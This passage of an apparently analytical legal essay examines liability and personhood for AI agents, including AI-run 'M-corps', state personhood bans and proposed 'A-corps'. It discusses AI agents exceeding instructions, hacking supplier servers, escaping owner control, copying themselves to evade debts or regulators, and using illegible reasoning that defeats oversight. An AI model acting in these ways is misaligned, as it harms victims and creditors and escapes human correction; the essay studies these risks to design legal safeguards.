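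Blycha and colleagues reply that courts ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. They cite cases including *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which workmen left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, so the House of Lords found the workmen's employer liable.

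By the same reasoning, published reports of AI agents exceeding their instructions put everyone who deploys one on notice. An agent's unpredictability is then part of the foreseeable risk, and a company cannot use it as an excuse. This argument is strong for hacking, which agents have done repeatedly and publicly. It is less certain for Calo's car, where the result depends on how broadly the court describes the harm. Any car designer could foresee poisoning by exhaust fumes, but perhaps none could foresee a car starting itself at night.

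California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own (Markovic, 2026, *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*). They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, so AB 316 would not by itself decide the case of the car.

Strict liability would go further, making a defendant pay for the harm whether or not it was careless. If Mary's agent broke into a supplier's server to look for lower prices, Mary Inc. would owe damages even if Mary had chosen a reputable agent and given it sensible instructions. She would have a reason to use a safer agent, or none at all, even if no court could identify a precaution she had missed. Blycha and colleagues consider it an open question whether the law should go this far. They warn that businesses might stop using agents if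 they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. They have an interest in this point, because they are promoting a registration system meant to make that risk manageable.

Another option is to make humans supervise AI agents. Checking every action of an agent that takes 10,000 a day would take about 83 hours daily at 30 seconds per check, so supervisors would have to set limits in advance, such as a cap on spending, and keep the power to withdraw the agent's authority. Blycha and colleagues argue that no responsible director could approve an agent without such measures, and that directors also have to find out about agents their staff use without permission. Chesterman would likewise impose strict duties of oversight, make code traceable, and require those responsible to set aside money or buy insurance for possible harm.

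These replies work only if there is a human or a human-run company to act against. Brensing mentions two cases, from work by researchers at Google DeepMind, in which there may not be one. An "escaped" agent acts beyond its owner's control, and an "orphan" agent no longer has a principal. A court can still hold an escaped agent's owner liable for letting it get away, but that won't stop the agent, and with an orphan agent there may be nobody to sue.

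Even when the owner is solvent, making the owner pay affects the agent only as far as the owner can control it. Arbel and colleagues accept that tracing acts to humans is essential, but they doubt that humans will control agents well enough for tracing to be sufficient. They therefore also want a type of company run by AIs, the A-corp.

### Requiring a human in control of every company

People who think humans should answer for AI also worry about companies that AI runs without humans. *The Rights Monster* (2026), by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, calls such a company a "machine corporation", or M-corp. The company would be a legal person, so a victim could sue it and a regulator could fine it, but it might contain no human who had decided anything.

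Hoel and Aguirre argue that fines alone would deter an M-corp less than they deter a company with human managers. Suppose breaking a rule would earn $1 million and carry a 10% chance of a $5 million fine. The expected fine is $500,000, which leaves an expected profit of $500,000. A human manager also risks prison, which may be enough to change the decision. An M-corp has nobody to imprison, and the worst that can happen to it is a fine or dissolution.

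How much the threat of prison matters depends on how often managers are imprisoned. Where prosecutors usually settle for a fine, a human-run company has much the same incentives as an M-corp. The owners of an M-corp could presumably also go to prison if they had set it up to commit fraud. Hoel and Aguirre's argument is strongest when the owners are hard to find or did not know what the AI was doing.

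They also expect an M-corp's guilt to be hard to prove. A company's guilt often depends on what its employees intended. For an M-corp, the evidence of intent would be in its AI's reasoning logs, which could run to millions or even billions of documents. The logs may also become less legible, because some developers now train their models to use "neuralese", a term for machine reasoning that humans struggle to follow. A prosecutor could then have a complete record of an AI's decision but be unable to show a court what it meant.

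Copying makes enforcement harder still. In one of their scenarios, thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or the European Union. When regulators pursue one, the group files court challenges, moves whatever assets it can to the others and sets up new companies to hold them. Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack, in which one attacker runs many fake identities on a network, except that each identity here would be a registered company with the right to sue.

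The M-corp would also have a company's rights. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026), Hoel notes that American companies can spend money to influence elections, so an AI running one could too. Hoel and Aguirre worry that a draft Delaware bill for AI-managed companies would create this "slippery slope". AI systems would be able to use a company's political rights even though no legislature had voted to give them any.

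Their main remedy is to require every company that a jurisdiction charters or allows to operate to have at least one identifiable human with real control and responsibility. They would also create a national registry that gives each AI agent an ID, like a license plate, and ties it to a human supervisor. They would ban AI reasoning that people cannot read, and make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability for harm. For companies registered abroad, they suggest using international anti-money-laundering standards to cut M-corps off from banks.

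Hoel and Aguirre admit that they haven't worked out how far one jurisdiction can restrict companies formed in another, or how to stop people from taking money to pose as the human in charge. A student might accept $200 a month to be the registered controller of forty companies she has never looked at. This would break the rule because she would have no real control, but a regulator would have to find that out, and her savings would cover little of the victims' losses.

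The registry also raises the problem of counting agents again. Giving every short-lived instance its own ID would be impractical. Using one ID for everything a customer's account does is manageable, but the registry is then in effect a list of responsible people. That may be enough for Hoel and Aguirre, who want to find a responsible human.

### State laws against AI personhood

State legislators have mostly taken a simpler approach and declared that AI systems are not persons. Idaho did so in 2022 with a statute providing that "artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". North Dakota followed in April 2023 by excluding AI from its legal definition of a person. Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) quotes the bill's sponsor, Cole Christensen, on how far AI had expanded in a single year. Under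 Utah's 2024 law, a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI, among many other things. Tennessee has passed a similar law.

At least one bill that would deny legal status to AI was mainly a response to legal rights for nature. In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights. Three months later, state representative Hunter Abell introduced a bill against legal status for nonhuman entities, calling it a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda". According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's definitions and its list of eleven excluded categories, which includes AI, the weather and astronomical objects.

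These laws would stop a court or agency from treating an AI system as a person that could, for instance, sue in its own name. It is less clear whether they forbid smaller steps, such as a legislature letting an AI system hold a fund for paying victims but giving it no other rights. On Kurki's account of personhood as a bundle, that system could have one element of personhood without being a person, while on the Orthodox View a single right would make it a person.

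The laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah probably would not reach an ordinary company that an AI manages, because the legal person is the company and all three states still treat companies as persons. Markovic draws the same conclusion about the state bans in general. A bill introduced in Ohio in fall 2025 provides that "No AI system shall be granted the status of person", but it would also bar AI systems from serving as corporate officers or directors and put all liability for AI harm on human owners, developers and deployers.

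The Ohio bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wants to prevent people from using "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a legal defense, according to *What is a person?*, a newsletter article on state AI bills. In September 2026, Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel proposed similar legislation, which would confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

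Denying personhood does little to defeat that defense. Air Canada lost without a statute denying AI personhood. A company that blames its AI usually doesn't have to claim that the AI is a person, only that the company took reasonable care and could not have foreseen what happened. A ban on personhood does not address that argument. AB 316 deals with the excuse more directly and does not mention personhood. The part of Camuel's proposal about criminal liability could have a similar effect in Kentucky, depending on its wording.

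Heather Alexander, who studies citizenship law, and the researcher Lucius Caviola argue in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) that legislators should not yet make a lasting decision about legal personhood for AI. They count bills on the subject in twelve states since 2022. Wisconsin's AB 959, for example, would have barred AI systems from marrying or holding any other legal rights or responsibilities, and would have declared that they are not conscious, sentient or self-aware. Alexander and Caviola find declarations about consciousness especially unwise, because a legislature cannot settle a scientific and philosophical question by vote. They consider legal personhood a harder question, with possible benefits and drawbacks.

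Hoel would answer that waiting is dangerous, because rights are inherently a form of freedom from control. Alexander and the philosopher Jonathan Simon dispute this in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), arguing that an AI system could have rights and still be shut down, as long as the authorities weighed its rights against other people's and followed a fair procedure. States already dissolve companies, which also have rights.

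The bans probably change little in practice for now. American courts were not about to recognize an AI system as a person, and a legislature can repeal its own statute. But repeal takes time and votes, and until then a state with a broadly worded ban might be unable to try even a limited form of legal status for AI.

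## The case for making an AI system a legal person itself

Some people argue that an AI system deserves legal personhood for its own sake, perhaps because it can suffer or has interests that others ought to respect. Others argue that recognizing it as a legal person would be useful to people, for example by giving a creditor a party to sue when nobody can find a human owner.

The claim that legal personhood for AI systems would be useful and the claim that AI systems can be wronged don't depend on each other. Corporations are legal persons because this is useful, even though nobody thinks they feel pain. Animals feel pain, but the law classes them as property and protects them by imposing duties on people. Proof that an AI system was conscious would therefore not show that it should have a bank account, and giving it an account could help creditors even if deleting the system would not wrong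 it.

### Solum's trustee

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, the American law professor Solum (1992) imagined two hypothetical cases. In one, somebody tries to appoint an AI as a trustee to manage property for another person's benefit. In the other, an AI claims the individual rights in the US Constitution.

Solum wanted to see how philosophical arguments about machine intelligence would fare in court. One was John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man in a room who knows no Chinese follows an English rulebook for matching the shapes of Chinese characters. His replies convince people outside that he understands Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program can't by itself amount to understanding. Solum asked for the "cash value" of such arguments, meaning the practical difference the missing understanding would make.

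Whether an AI really understands what it is doing might matter very little if it serves as a trustee. Parents who leave money for a child's education want a trustee that follows the terms, invests sensibly and can make good any loss. If an AI did all that for twenty years, a court would have little reason to care that it never really understood the word "money". Constitutional rights are different, because it is hard to see why an AI should have a right for its own sake if there is nobody there to benefit.

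In 1992, as Solum said, the question was only theoretical because no program had the capacities that would justify a serious inquiry by a judge. *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning* returned to both cases about 25 years later, when machines were already replacing cashiers and bank tellers. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) discuss a case similar to the trustee, in which a woman's will names an AI trained on her personal data as executor of her estate. They think the AI's competence and faithfulness to her values matter, but not its consciousness. They also see a case for having a human sign off and take responsibility for a fair outcome.

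### Electronic persons

The best-known official proposal is a resolution on robots that the European Parliament (2017) adopted that February. *Civil law rules on robotics* gives the vote as 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. The resolution asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to study several ways of compensating people for damage caused by robots. Producers or owners could be required to buy insurance, as car owners are. A fund could cover uninsured damage, and those who paid into it might get limited liability in return. Each robot could have a registration number that anyone could use to look up its fund, the contributors and the limit on claims for property damage.

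Parliament listed "electronic persons" last, as a long-run possibility. It stated that, for the time being, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". Parliament was concerned with compensation and did not claim that robots deserved anything.

Many opponents nevertheless answered as if it had. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) describes a 2018 open letter in which 285 political leaders, researchers and other experts found it "highly counter-intuitive" to call machines persons when they lack free will, self-awareness and moral agency. But a corporation has no self-awareness either, so this is a weak objection to a status meant only for compensating victims. Chesterman raises a stronger objection, that an electronic person might own nothing.

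The Commission later proposed an AI Liability Directive that treated AI systems as objects. It would have made companies disclose evidence and let courts presume that a defendant had caused the harm unless the defendant showed otherwise. The Commission withdrew the proposal in early 2025, and the EU has not adopted electronic personhood either.

### What American courts have asked

An American court might in principle recognize an AI system as a legal person without legislation. Alexander and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of US decisions that found little support among judges for doing so. The survey covers case law from 1809 onward. Its author searched for phrases such as "legal person", "artificial entities" and "juridical person", excluded disputes about fetuses, and stopped when new terms produced no new cases. One round of searches covered only decisions before 1947, the date the survey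 gives for a federal statute that defines "person" to include corporations.

This left 53 decisions, ten of them from the Supreme Court. The author then labeled each reason a court gave for treating an entity as a legal person and merged overlapping labels until 32 remained. The table shows how often some of these labels appeared.

| Reason | Share of the 53 cases |
|---|---|
| A statute makes the entity a person | 47% |
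| The entity can sue and be sued | 40% |
| A statute covers the entity by implication | 15% |
| The entity resembles a natural person | 6% |
| The entity has, or lacks, autonomy | 2% |

Scholars of AI personhood focus on autonomy, intelligence and awareness. The courts almost never mentioned these traits, and autonomy came up in only one case (2%). Some courts instead asked whether the entity was made up of individuals, which is true of a corporation but not of an AI system.

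The survey also found that courts often reasoned in a circle, treating the ability to sue as evidence of legal personhood when an entity can normally sue because it is a legal person. An AI system could never pass that test, since it can't sue until somebody recognizes it as a legal person.

The author concluded that existing case law does not support personhood for AI and should make legislators hesitate too. The first conclusion is convincing, although counting the judges' reasons does not show which ones decided a case. The judges also had little cause to discuss autonomy, because they were dealing with bodies such as corporations and government units. The advice to legislators is less convincing, because if a statute is the usual source of legal personhood, a legislature can create a new kind of legal person.

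In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, Ehrett (2026) expects American law to eventually recognize some form of AI personhood. Law develops by analogy, and courts have already given corporations rights that the American tradition once reserved for human beings. In 2010, for example, the Supreme Court applied freedom of speech to corporations. A lawyer for an AI system could cite such cases, and an opponent could reply that an AI system, unlike a corporation, has no members to speak for.

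### Creating a person or recognizing one

Alexander and colleagues argue that "giving rights" to an AI system could mean two different things, because the law has two kinds of person. A fictional person, such as a corporation, exists because the law creates it. Legislators choose its rights for practical reasons and can take them back. A non-fictional person, such as a human being, already exists, and the law only recognizes that fact. Alexander and colleagues call this recognition legal identity. It brings rights that a state normally cannot withdraw, including life, due process and freedom from slavery.

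Their example is Grandpa, who runs an art supply business. A court can dissolve the business but not him. Similarly, a legislature could set up a company whose duties concerned an AI system, but the system itself would still be an object. They interpret New Zealand's Whanganui River law of 2017 the same way. It created bodies of Māori and government representatives to look after the river, and on their view those bodies are the legal persons. This works for a river because the questions of whether it can marry or should be freed don't arise.

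Copying, retraining and merging cause much more trouble for legal identity than for a fictional person. A birth certificate still identifies a woman at 50 because she has lived in one continuous body since it was issued. An AI system has no such body, so if someone copies it, an official has to decide which copy the certificate describes. If the developer retrains it, the official has to decide whether the same individual has learned something or a new one has replaced it. If two systems merge, someone has to work out whose debts survive.

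A company's founders and the legislature can settle these matters in advance. A charter could let the company act through whichever version of a model its directors approve. Copying a company's software does not copy the company. Similarly, merging two models would not merge the companies that used them unless the companies also agreed to merge. Nobody would need to discover "deep metaphysical truths" about the AI, as Alexander and colleagues put it. But they doubt that this would achieve much today, because AI developers can already set up subsidiaries, and moving liability to a subsidiary does not help a victim.

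They tentatively prefer legal identity for some future systems because they think the law will become incoherent if people treat humanoid robots as companions and equals while courts treat them as objects. They do not argue that these systems will be conscious and therefore deserve rights. People may want to marry their robots, leave them money or set them free. One country might let a robot inherit a house while its neighbor counted the robot as part of the estate. Saudi Arabia gave a robot "citizenship" in 2017 and Utah ruled out AI personhood in 2024, so conflicts of this kind are at least conceivable.

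They argue that a company or other fictional person could not solve these problems, because the company would hold the rights rather than the robot. A court could take the rights away, and some rights, such as liberty and the vote, do not suit companies. They compare this to slavery, which ended when states freed the slaves and would not have ended if states had set up corporations to control them.

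This argument would grant robots a status normally reserved for beings that have it in their own right, and would do so to keep the law coherent, which benefits everybody. It depends heavily on a forecast of how people will treat robots. Some of the conflicts also have simpler solutions. For example, a trust like those that some US states allow for pets could pay for a robot's upkeep. Conflicts over marriage would be harder to solve, because a trust could not make a robot a spouse.

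To grant AI systems legal identity, a government would also have to choose a criterion for which systems qualify, such as sentience or moral agency, define it, and detect it in a particular system. Alexander and colleagues reply that the drafters of the 1951 Refugee Convention disagreed just as deeply about who counts as a refugee, and still produced a definition that officials use. They suggest that a court or agency could issue an "existence certificate", modeled on a passport or nationality certificate. They would continue to treat current systems as objects.

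### Choosing rights and duties one at a time

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, reject the choice between these two kinds of person. They think communities grant personhood for their own purposes, whether to humans, companies or rivers. On their view, legislators should ask which rights and duties it would be useful to give a particular AI agent, without having to settle what the agent really is. Like Kurki, they treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties, but they put more emphasis on choosing a different combination for each use. An agent might be able to make contracts and face penalties without being able to vote, and nobody would have to determine whether it was conscious.

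Their one firm requirement is that the agent be addressable. It needs a stable name or registration so that others can identify it, communicate with it and impose consequences on it. This would give the law an "individual" to deal with, even if the software behind it had no natural boundary.

They mainly have in mind agents with no human to answer for them. Suppose an agent earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes a serious loss. A law requiring every agent to have a human owner or guardian would not help the victim, because the owner is dead. Such a law might at least let the authorities switch off ownerless agents before they did any damage. But Leibo and colleagues point out that some of these agents might be useful, such as one that many businesses trust to settle their disputes.

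Leibo and colleagues use the arrest of a ship as their model. When a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the claim. They see this as treating the ship as a person for a limited purpose. Alexander and colleagues say that an action against a thing gives it no legal standing and only lets a court bind everyone with an interest in it. On either reading, the claimant gets paid because the ship is valuable and is in port. If a court seized an AI agent's software, someone else might still have a copy.

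Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest that a court could seize the agent's money or its registered title, meaning its right to do business. They also propose a "digital peculium". In Roman law, a peculium was a fund that an owner gave a slave to trade with, and the owner was liable only up to the fund's value. An AI agent would similarly need registered capital or insurance before it could operate. Owning something might also give the agent a reason to behave, because a court could take it away. Alexander and colleagues mention an early experiment of this kind, in which Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish offered Claude financial incentives and donated to a charity of its "choosing".

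Alexander and colleagues consider hybrid forms of personhood incoherent. A legislature can appoint people to act for an AI system, as it does for a company, or recognize that the system is a person in its own right. In their view, the legislature can't turn an object into a person just by declaring it one. Leibo and colleagues would ask what practical difference this distinction makes. It seems to make very little difference for debts, since Alexander and colleagues accept that a company attached to an AI system could hold the money and insurance. It matters more for protection against deletion, because a company's directors could give up the company's rights even if the AI objected.

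Under the pragmatic view of Leibo and colleagues, a family could protect an AI trained on a dead grandmother's messages because of what it means to the family, whether or not it can feel anything. But if an AI system could suffer and no community found it useful to protect, their theory would give nobody grounds for calling that a mistake.

### A debtor that gets copied

In the earlier example, an AI agent owes a supplier $5,000 and then makes a full copy of itself. Suppose here that the agent is a legal person and has only $1,000 in the bank. The copy takes over the original's customers and earns $6,000, while the original earns nothing more. The table shows what the supplier could collect under four possible rules.

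| Rule | From the original | From the copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original owes the debt | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Each owes half | $1,000 | $2,500 | $3,500 |
| Both owe the whole debt until the supplier has been paid once | $1,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| Each owes a separate $5,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 |

If a debt to a supplier stays only with the original agent, any agent in debt can escape by copying itself. Dividing the debt among the copies is little better, because an agent that made 10,000 copies could leave each of them owing 50 cents, and no supplier would sue for that. If the original and the copy each owed the full amount separately, the supplier would be paid twice. Making both liable for one debt, which lawyers call joint and several liability, protects the supplier best, but it could be unfair if a thief had made the copy, or if someone had lent the copy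 money without knowing about the old debt.

American courts would probably reject all four rules today and leave the supplier to pursue whoever owned or used the agent.

A court that followed Solum's demand for practical consequences would ask how each rule affected the supplier, rather than which copy really made the promise. It might well decide on joint liability. If the agent were a trustee, the court could also say that it had appointed only one trustee, so the copy had no power over the property until a court appointed it too.

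The European Parliament's list offers another method, though it concerned damage rather than unpaid bills. The supplier could claim against the fund linked to the robot's registration number. Nobody would have to decide which copy owed the money, but the supplier would collect only what the fund contained. A legislature could also forbid a copy to trade until it had its own number and fund.

On Alexander and colleagues' account, the answer is easy if the debtor is a company attached to the agent, because the company still owes the $5,000. If the agent itself had legal identity, the original could keep the existence certificate, and the copy could get its own only if it accepted joint liability. But a certificate is supposed to recognize a fact about who somebody is, and two complete copies have equally good claims to be the agent that made the promise. Choosing the one on the old server would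 be a decision made for convenience, much like those legislators make about companies.

Alexander and colleagues could reply that the law often works with imperfect rules. That is a reasonable defense when $5,000 is at stake, but a weaker one if the agent without a certificate also loses its freedom. If the state recognized both copies, it could not delete one just to simplify the accounts, although a right to exist might not rule out every shutdown. Alexander and colleagues would recognize only AI systems that were "suitably individuated". A legislature could take that to exclude any system that anyone can freely copy, which would avoid the problem but also exclude most current systems.

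Leibo and colleagues' scheme could attach the debt to the original agent's registered title. If the original did not pay, a court could seize the title, and the original could no longer legally do business. They worry that a penalized agent will clone itself and get new credentials, so they would have a register record which agent created which. A registrar could then refuse to register the copy until somebody paid the $5,000. They also suggest that before an agent gets its own main key, institutions should consider whether it can pay for damage that it "or its descendants" may cause. This might make the original liable for the copy's later debts too. The scheme depends on customers refusing to deal with unregistered agents. Otherwise, the copy can trade without a title and keep its $6,000.

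In a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank suggests another way to reach the copy's money. Zucca warns that owners could split their business among many AI entities with hardly any capital, because creating one costs almost nothing. His remedy includes combining the liability of all entities under common control. If one owner controlled both copies, the supplier could collect the full $5,000 without proving that they were the same agent. If the copies had no owner and operated independently, nobody would control both, and the supplier would need a rule that made the copy liable because of its origin.

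## The case for giving legal identity to a company run by AI

If an AI agent owes $5,000 and then copies itself, a court that treats AI systems as legal persons has to decide which copy owes the money. Arbel and colleagues would avoid this question by making the debtor a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. The A-corp would owe the $5,000 no matter how many times its software copied itself, and no AI would have a legal identity outside the company.

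An ordinary company could owe the money too, but Arbel and colleagues claim, more ambitiously, that A-corps would supply both thin and thick identity. Each A-corp would provide thin identity by linking the acts of its AIs to a disclosed human owner, which mostly requires keeping good records. For thick identity, they expect AIs that share a stable set of goals to end up controlling each A-corp, so that a fine on the company would affect the agent that misbehaved. This prediction about how AIs will act once they have something to lose is much less certain.

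### Why human liability might not be enough

Arbel and colleagues agree that courts should hold people responsible for harm they could have prevented. Some of those people will be dead, abroad or bankrupt, but the main argument is about owners who are easy to find and able to pay.

In a hypothetical legal system, courts can hold only Wal-Mart liable when one of its employees goes on a murderous rampage. Wal-Mart should be liable if a manager ordered the killings or if it could easily have screened the employee out. But a company usually can't know what such a person is planning. The employee does know, and can easily prevent the murders by not committing them, so the law needs a way to influence the employee directly.

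Arbel and colleagues think AI agents are in a similar position. Developers train a model by rewarding some outputs and penalizing others, and the model generalizes from these examples, though not always as the developers hoped. Similarly, a puppy scolded for urinating in the living room may conclude that the bedroom is allowed. Further training on problems with checkable answers makes the model persist until it reaches a goal. The provider then adds a system prompt and the user adds a request. No human fully controls the result, and an owner who checked every decision would lose the benefit of having an agent.

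The comparison with Wal-Mart is weaker than it looks because Wal-Mart cannot redesign its employees, while a developer can retrain a model and a user can switch to another one. Arbel and colleagues argue that making owners pay deters nothing when they had no practical way to prevent the harm. That may be true of the precautions Mary takes once her ordering agent is running, but strict liability could still change her decision to use that agent. So the argument supports penalizing agents as well as owners better than it supports exempting owners from liability.

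A penalty also has to fall on the right agent. In the earlier example of the twins Anna and Betty, whether to punish one or both depended on whether they shared goals, which nothing about their bodies would reveal. Arbel and colleagues mention a paternity dispute in Brazil in which a DNA test could not show which of two identical twins was the father, and neither would admit it. The court ordered both to pay child support. That was good for the child, but one of the men had to support a child he hadn't fathered. Fining all the copies of a model for what one did would be similarly unfair if the copies had separate goals, and it might not deter the one responsible.

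### How an A-corp would work

The founders of an A-corp would have to disclose its owners, and a later sale of the company would take effect only once it was on the public record. The company would have a unique number, because people easily confuse trade names. It could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and its owners would normally have limited liability.

The owner would give an AI manager the company's master key, a secret code used to sign the company's actions. (In a later summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, the government issues the key.) An AI with this key could spend the company's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. The AI could also issue tokens, which are credentials with narrower powers, and revoke them at any time. A token might allow only certain tasks, expire on a set date or have a spending limit.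 Many businesses already use similar controls on what their staff can do in programs such as Slack.

A national register would list each A-corp's owners and its public keys, which let anyone check a signature but not forge one. It could also publish the limits on what each agent may do, for example that it may commit the company to no more than $10,000.

Suppose Mary sets up an A-corp to do the buying for her veterinary practice and gives the master key to an instance of Claude. This instance starts a second one and issues it a token for purchases of up to $100, valid until Friday. The first instance also gives a cheap Qwen agent a token that lets it look at prices but not buy anything. The Qwen agent finds bandages for $80, and the second Claude instance sends the supplier an order signed with its token.

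The supplier's software takes a fraction of a second to look up the A-corp in the register, confirm that the signature traces to the company's key, and check that $80 is within the limit. The A-corp now has a contract and owes $80. An order for $140 would have failed the check, as a card payment does when it exceeds the cardholder's limit. If the A-corp never pays, the supplier can sue it and use the records to trace the token to the master key, the company and Mary.

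A supplier to a registered company run by AI would not need to know whether it is dealing with the same instance as last week. A distributor dealing with a human agent, such as a bar manager, often has to judge whether her position gives her the authority to sign, but the register would show whether an agent has that authority.

In return for this certainty, the A-corp gives up the defense, available to ordinary companies like Wal-Mart, that an employee acted outside the scope of the job. It could not use this defense for an act signed with its credentials, because the law would not recognize the AI as a separate agent. If the second Claude instance bought $80 of bandages in the wrong size, the A-corp would still have to pay. But if the Qwen agent emailed the supplier promising to buy 500 boxes, the A-corp would owe nothing, because the agent had no token for that purchase.

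A rule that attributes only signed acts to an A-corp works better for contracts than for harms. A supplier can refuse an unsigned order, but an AI that breaks into a supplier's server has no reason to sign the break-in. The A-corp could therefore avoid liability for the acts its AIs have the most reason to hide. A workable law would need another way to attribute those acts, such as tracing which company paid for the computing power used in the attack.

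### Why a company might come to match an agent

The argument that A-corps would supply thick identity has five premises:

1. AI agents pursue goals, and they change their behavior when something makes those goals harder to achieve.
2. Whatever their goals, they need resources, above all the computing power they run on.
3. They will hold those resources through A-corps.
4. An AI with a company's master key will therefore share full control only with AIs that it is confident have the same goals.
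5. If it chooses badly, the company will run out of money.

If all five are true, the companies that survive will be those whose AIs share the same goals, and a fine will make those goals harder to achieve. Nobody outside the company has to know how many AIs it contains or what their goals are.

To illustrate how control would spread, Arbel and colleagues imagine two instances of Claude, one assigned to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. The Istanbul instance holds an A-corp's master key, and the Copenhagen instance asks for a share of control. If the Istanbul instance agrees, the Copenhagen instance might spend the money on its own flight, and no court would reverse the purchase, because the company had signed for it. The Istanbul instance might therefore let the other only research the price of a car to the airport at first, and extend its powers as trust grew.

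The Copenhagen instance might accept, since it can achieve nothing without a company's resources. An A-corp could even employ AIs with quite different goals, in exchange for letting them use some of its computing power for their own projects. Ordinary companies similarly employ stock clerks who may not share the founders' vision.

If the Istanbul instance misjudged the other and gave it full control, each would have reason to spend the company's money before the other could. The company would soon be unable to buy computing power, and its AIs would stop running. Arbel and colleagues expect such failures to eliminate companies whose AIs are badly matched, much as competition eliminates badly run businesses today.

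### Whether AIs look after their resources

AIs clearly need resources, but an agent can fail to maintain the ones it needs. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, simulated a town of ten agents, all running on a Grok model. Agents lost energy over time and had to spend credits to recharge. In the first study, some died with credits left because they kept working but stopped recharging. The researchers saw the same pattern in the logs of Emergence World, the earlier simulation they based theirs on. For later runs, they added warnings and an automatic recharge.

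The model they used answers without reasoning first, and stronger models would probably do better. Arbel and colleagues could also reply that companies run by careless agents would fail. But that reply depends on the premise about failing companies, so their argument would rely less on the agents' prudence and more on selection among companies.

A keyholder also has to judge which other AIs share its goals. It might reasonably assume that an exact copy does, though even a copy can be a rival if each wants to do the job itself. If the other AI is a different model, or the same model with different instructions, the keyholder can only watch how it behaves and limit how much it can spend in the meantime.

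*The Static Agent Assumption* praises the A-corp's design but argues that it will fail. It objects that thick identity presupposes persistent agents with stable levels of intentionality, roughly the degree to which a system acts on beliefs and aims. This is only partly a problem for Arbel and colleagues, because they intend the company to last even if the AIs inside it are replaced. But careful delegation does not help if the keyholder's goals change. Beckmann and Butlin's evidence on personas suggests that a user might talk a model out of its usual character halfway through a job, which would leave the master key with an agent that has different goals, even though no one had handed it over.

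### Whether the AI or the owner controls the money

A fine on an A-corp influences the AI only if the AI loses something it would have used. In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues concede that an owner whose goals differ from the AI's might take all the company's assets as dividends and close it down. They add that the owner of a successful A-corp might prefer to pay its AIs a kind of salary by letting them use some of the assets for their own goals.

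Suppose Mary's A-corp earns $10,000 a month and she withdraws everything above $1,000. An AI that wants computing power for its own projects has at most $1,000 to lose. If the AI's goal is to make money for Mary, a fine works against that goal, but the AI can protect her by paying her quickly. Creditors normally can't reach what she has already withdrawn. If Mary instead leaves $100,000 in the company, the threat of a fine is much more serious, and so is the risk that the AI will misuse the money.

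If Mary can take back the master key whenever she likes, the AI controls the money only while she approves of what it does, and holding her liable might work as well as fining the company. If she can't, a fine affects the AI more, but she has given her money to a manager she cannot dismiss. The case for penalizing the AI through its company is therefore strongest when the human has given up most of the control, which few owners may want to do.

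### Starting a new company, and running many at once

An agent in trouble might start again with a new A-corp. Arbel and colleagues point out that a copy would have no assets unless the original gave up some of its own. They also expect the cost of registering and funding companies to discourage AIs from creating one for every instance, and note that AT&T has not set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers.

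These costs would matter less to an agent that was about to lose a lawsuit. If a new A-corp costs $1,000 to set up and the old one faces an $80,000 judgment, moving is cheap by comparison. Courts can reverse transfers of money made to cheat creditors, but the agent could still take its memory files and its knowledge of its customers. But the new company would need a human owner, and the register would show whether this was the same person as before. It would also have no reputation, which would matter more to a lender than to somebody buying a $20 phone case. Arbel and colleagues list evasion by switching identity among the objections they will answer, but they do not discuss it in their replies.

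They also say that A-corps can govern AIs whether or not copies care about each other, "as long as those copies are contained within the same A-corp". In practice, instances of a popular model might hold the master keys of thousands of companies with different owners. If each instance were content for any of them to succeed, fining one company would be like punishing Anna alone for what both twins wanted. Long and Teplica's experiments, however, give little reason to assume that copies will side with each other.

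Copies of an AI also tend to make the same mistakes. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite an Anthropic study which found that agents built on the same model make correlated choices, so one poor decision can recur across many of them. Bankrupting one A-corp would not correct the others unless their AIs learned of it or the developer changed the model. Arbel and colleagues expect developers to build models that are less likely to ruin their companies. But in that case humans make the correction in the next model, and existing companies may keep making the mistake.

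### Whether selection would work fast enough

Letting badly matched companies fail is a reasonable way to improve companies whose mistakes are small and frequent, but a poor way to prevent rare disasters, because such a company fails only after it has lost its money. If two AIs with different aims drain the funds of a company that manages a warehouse, the loss falls on the owner and on suppliers who chose to deal with it. If an AI whose company has $50,000 causes a $5 million injury, the company's failure comes too late to help the victim.

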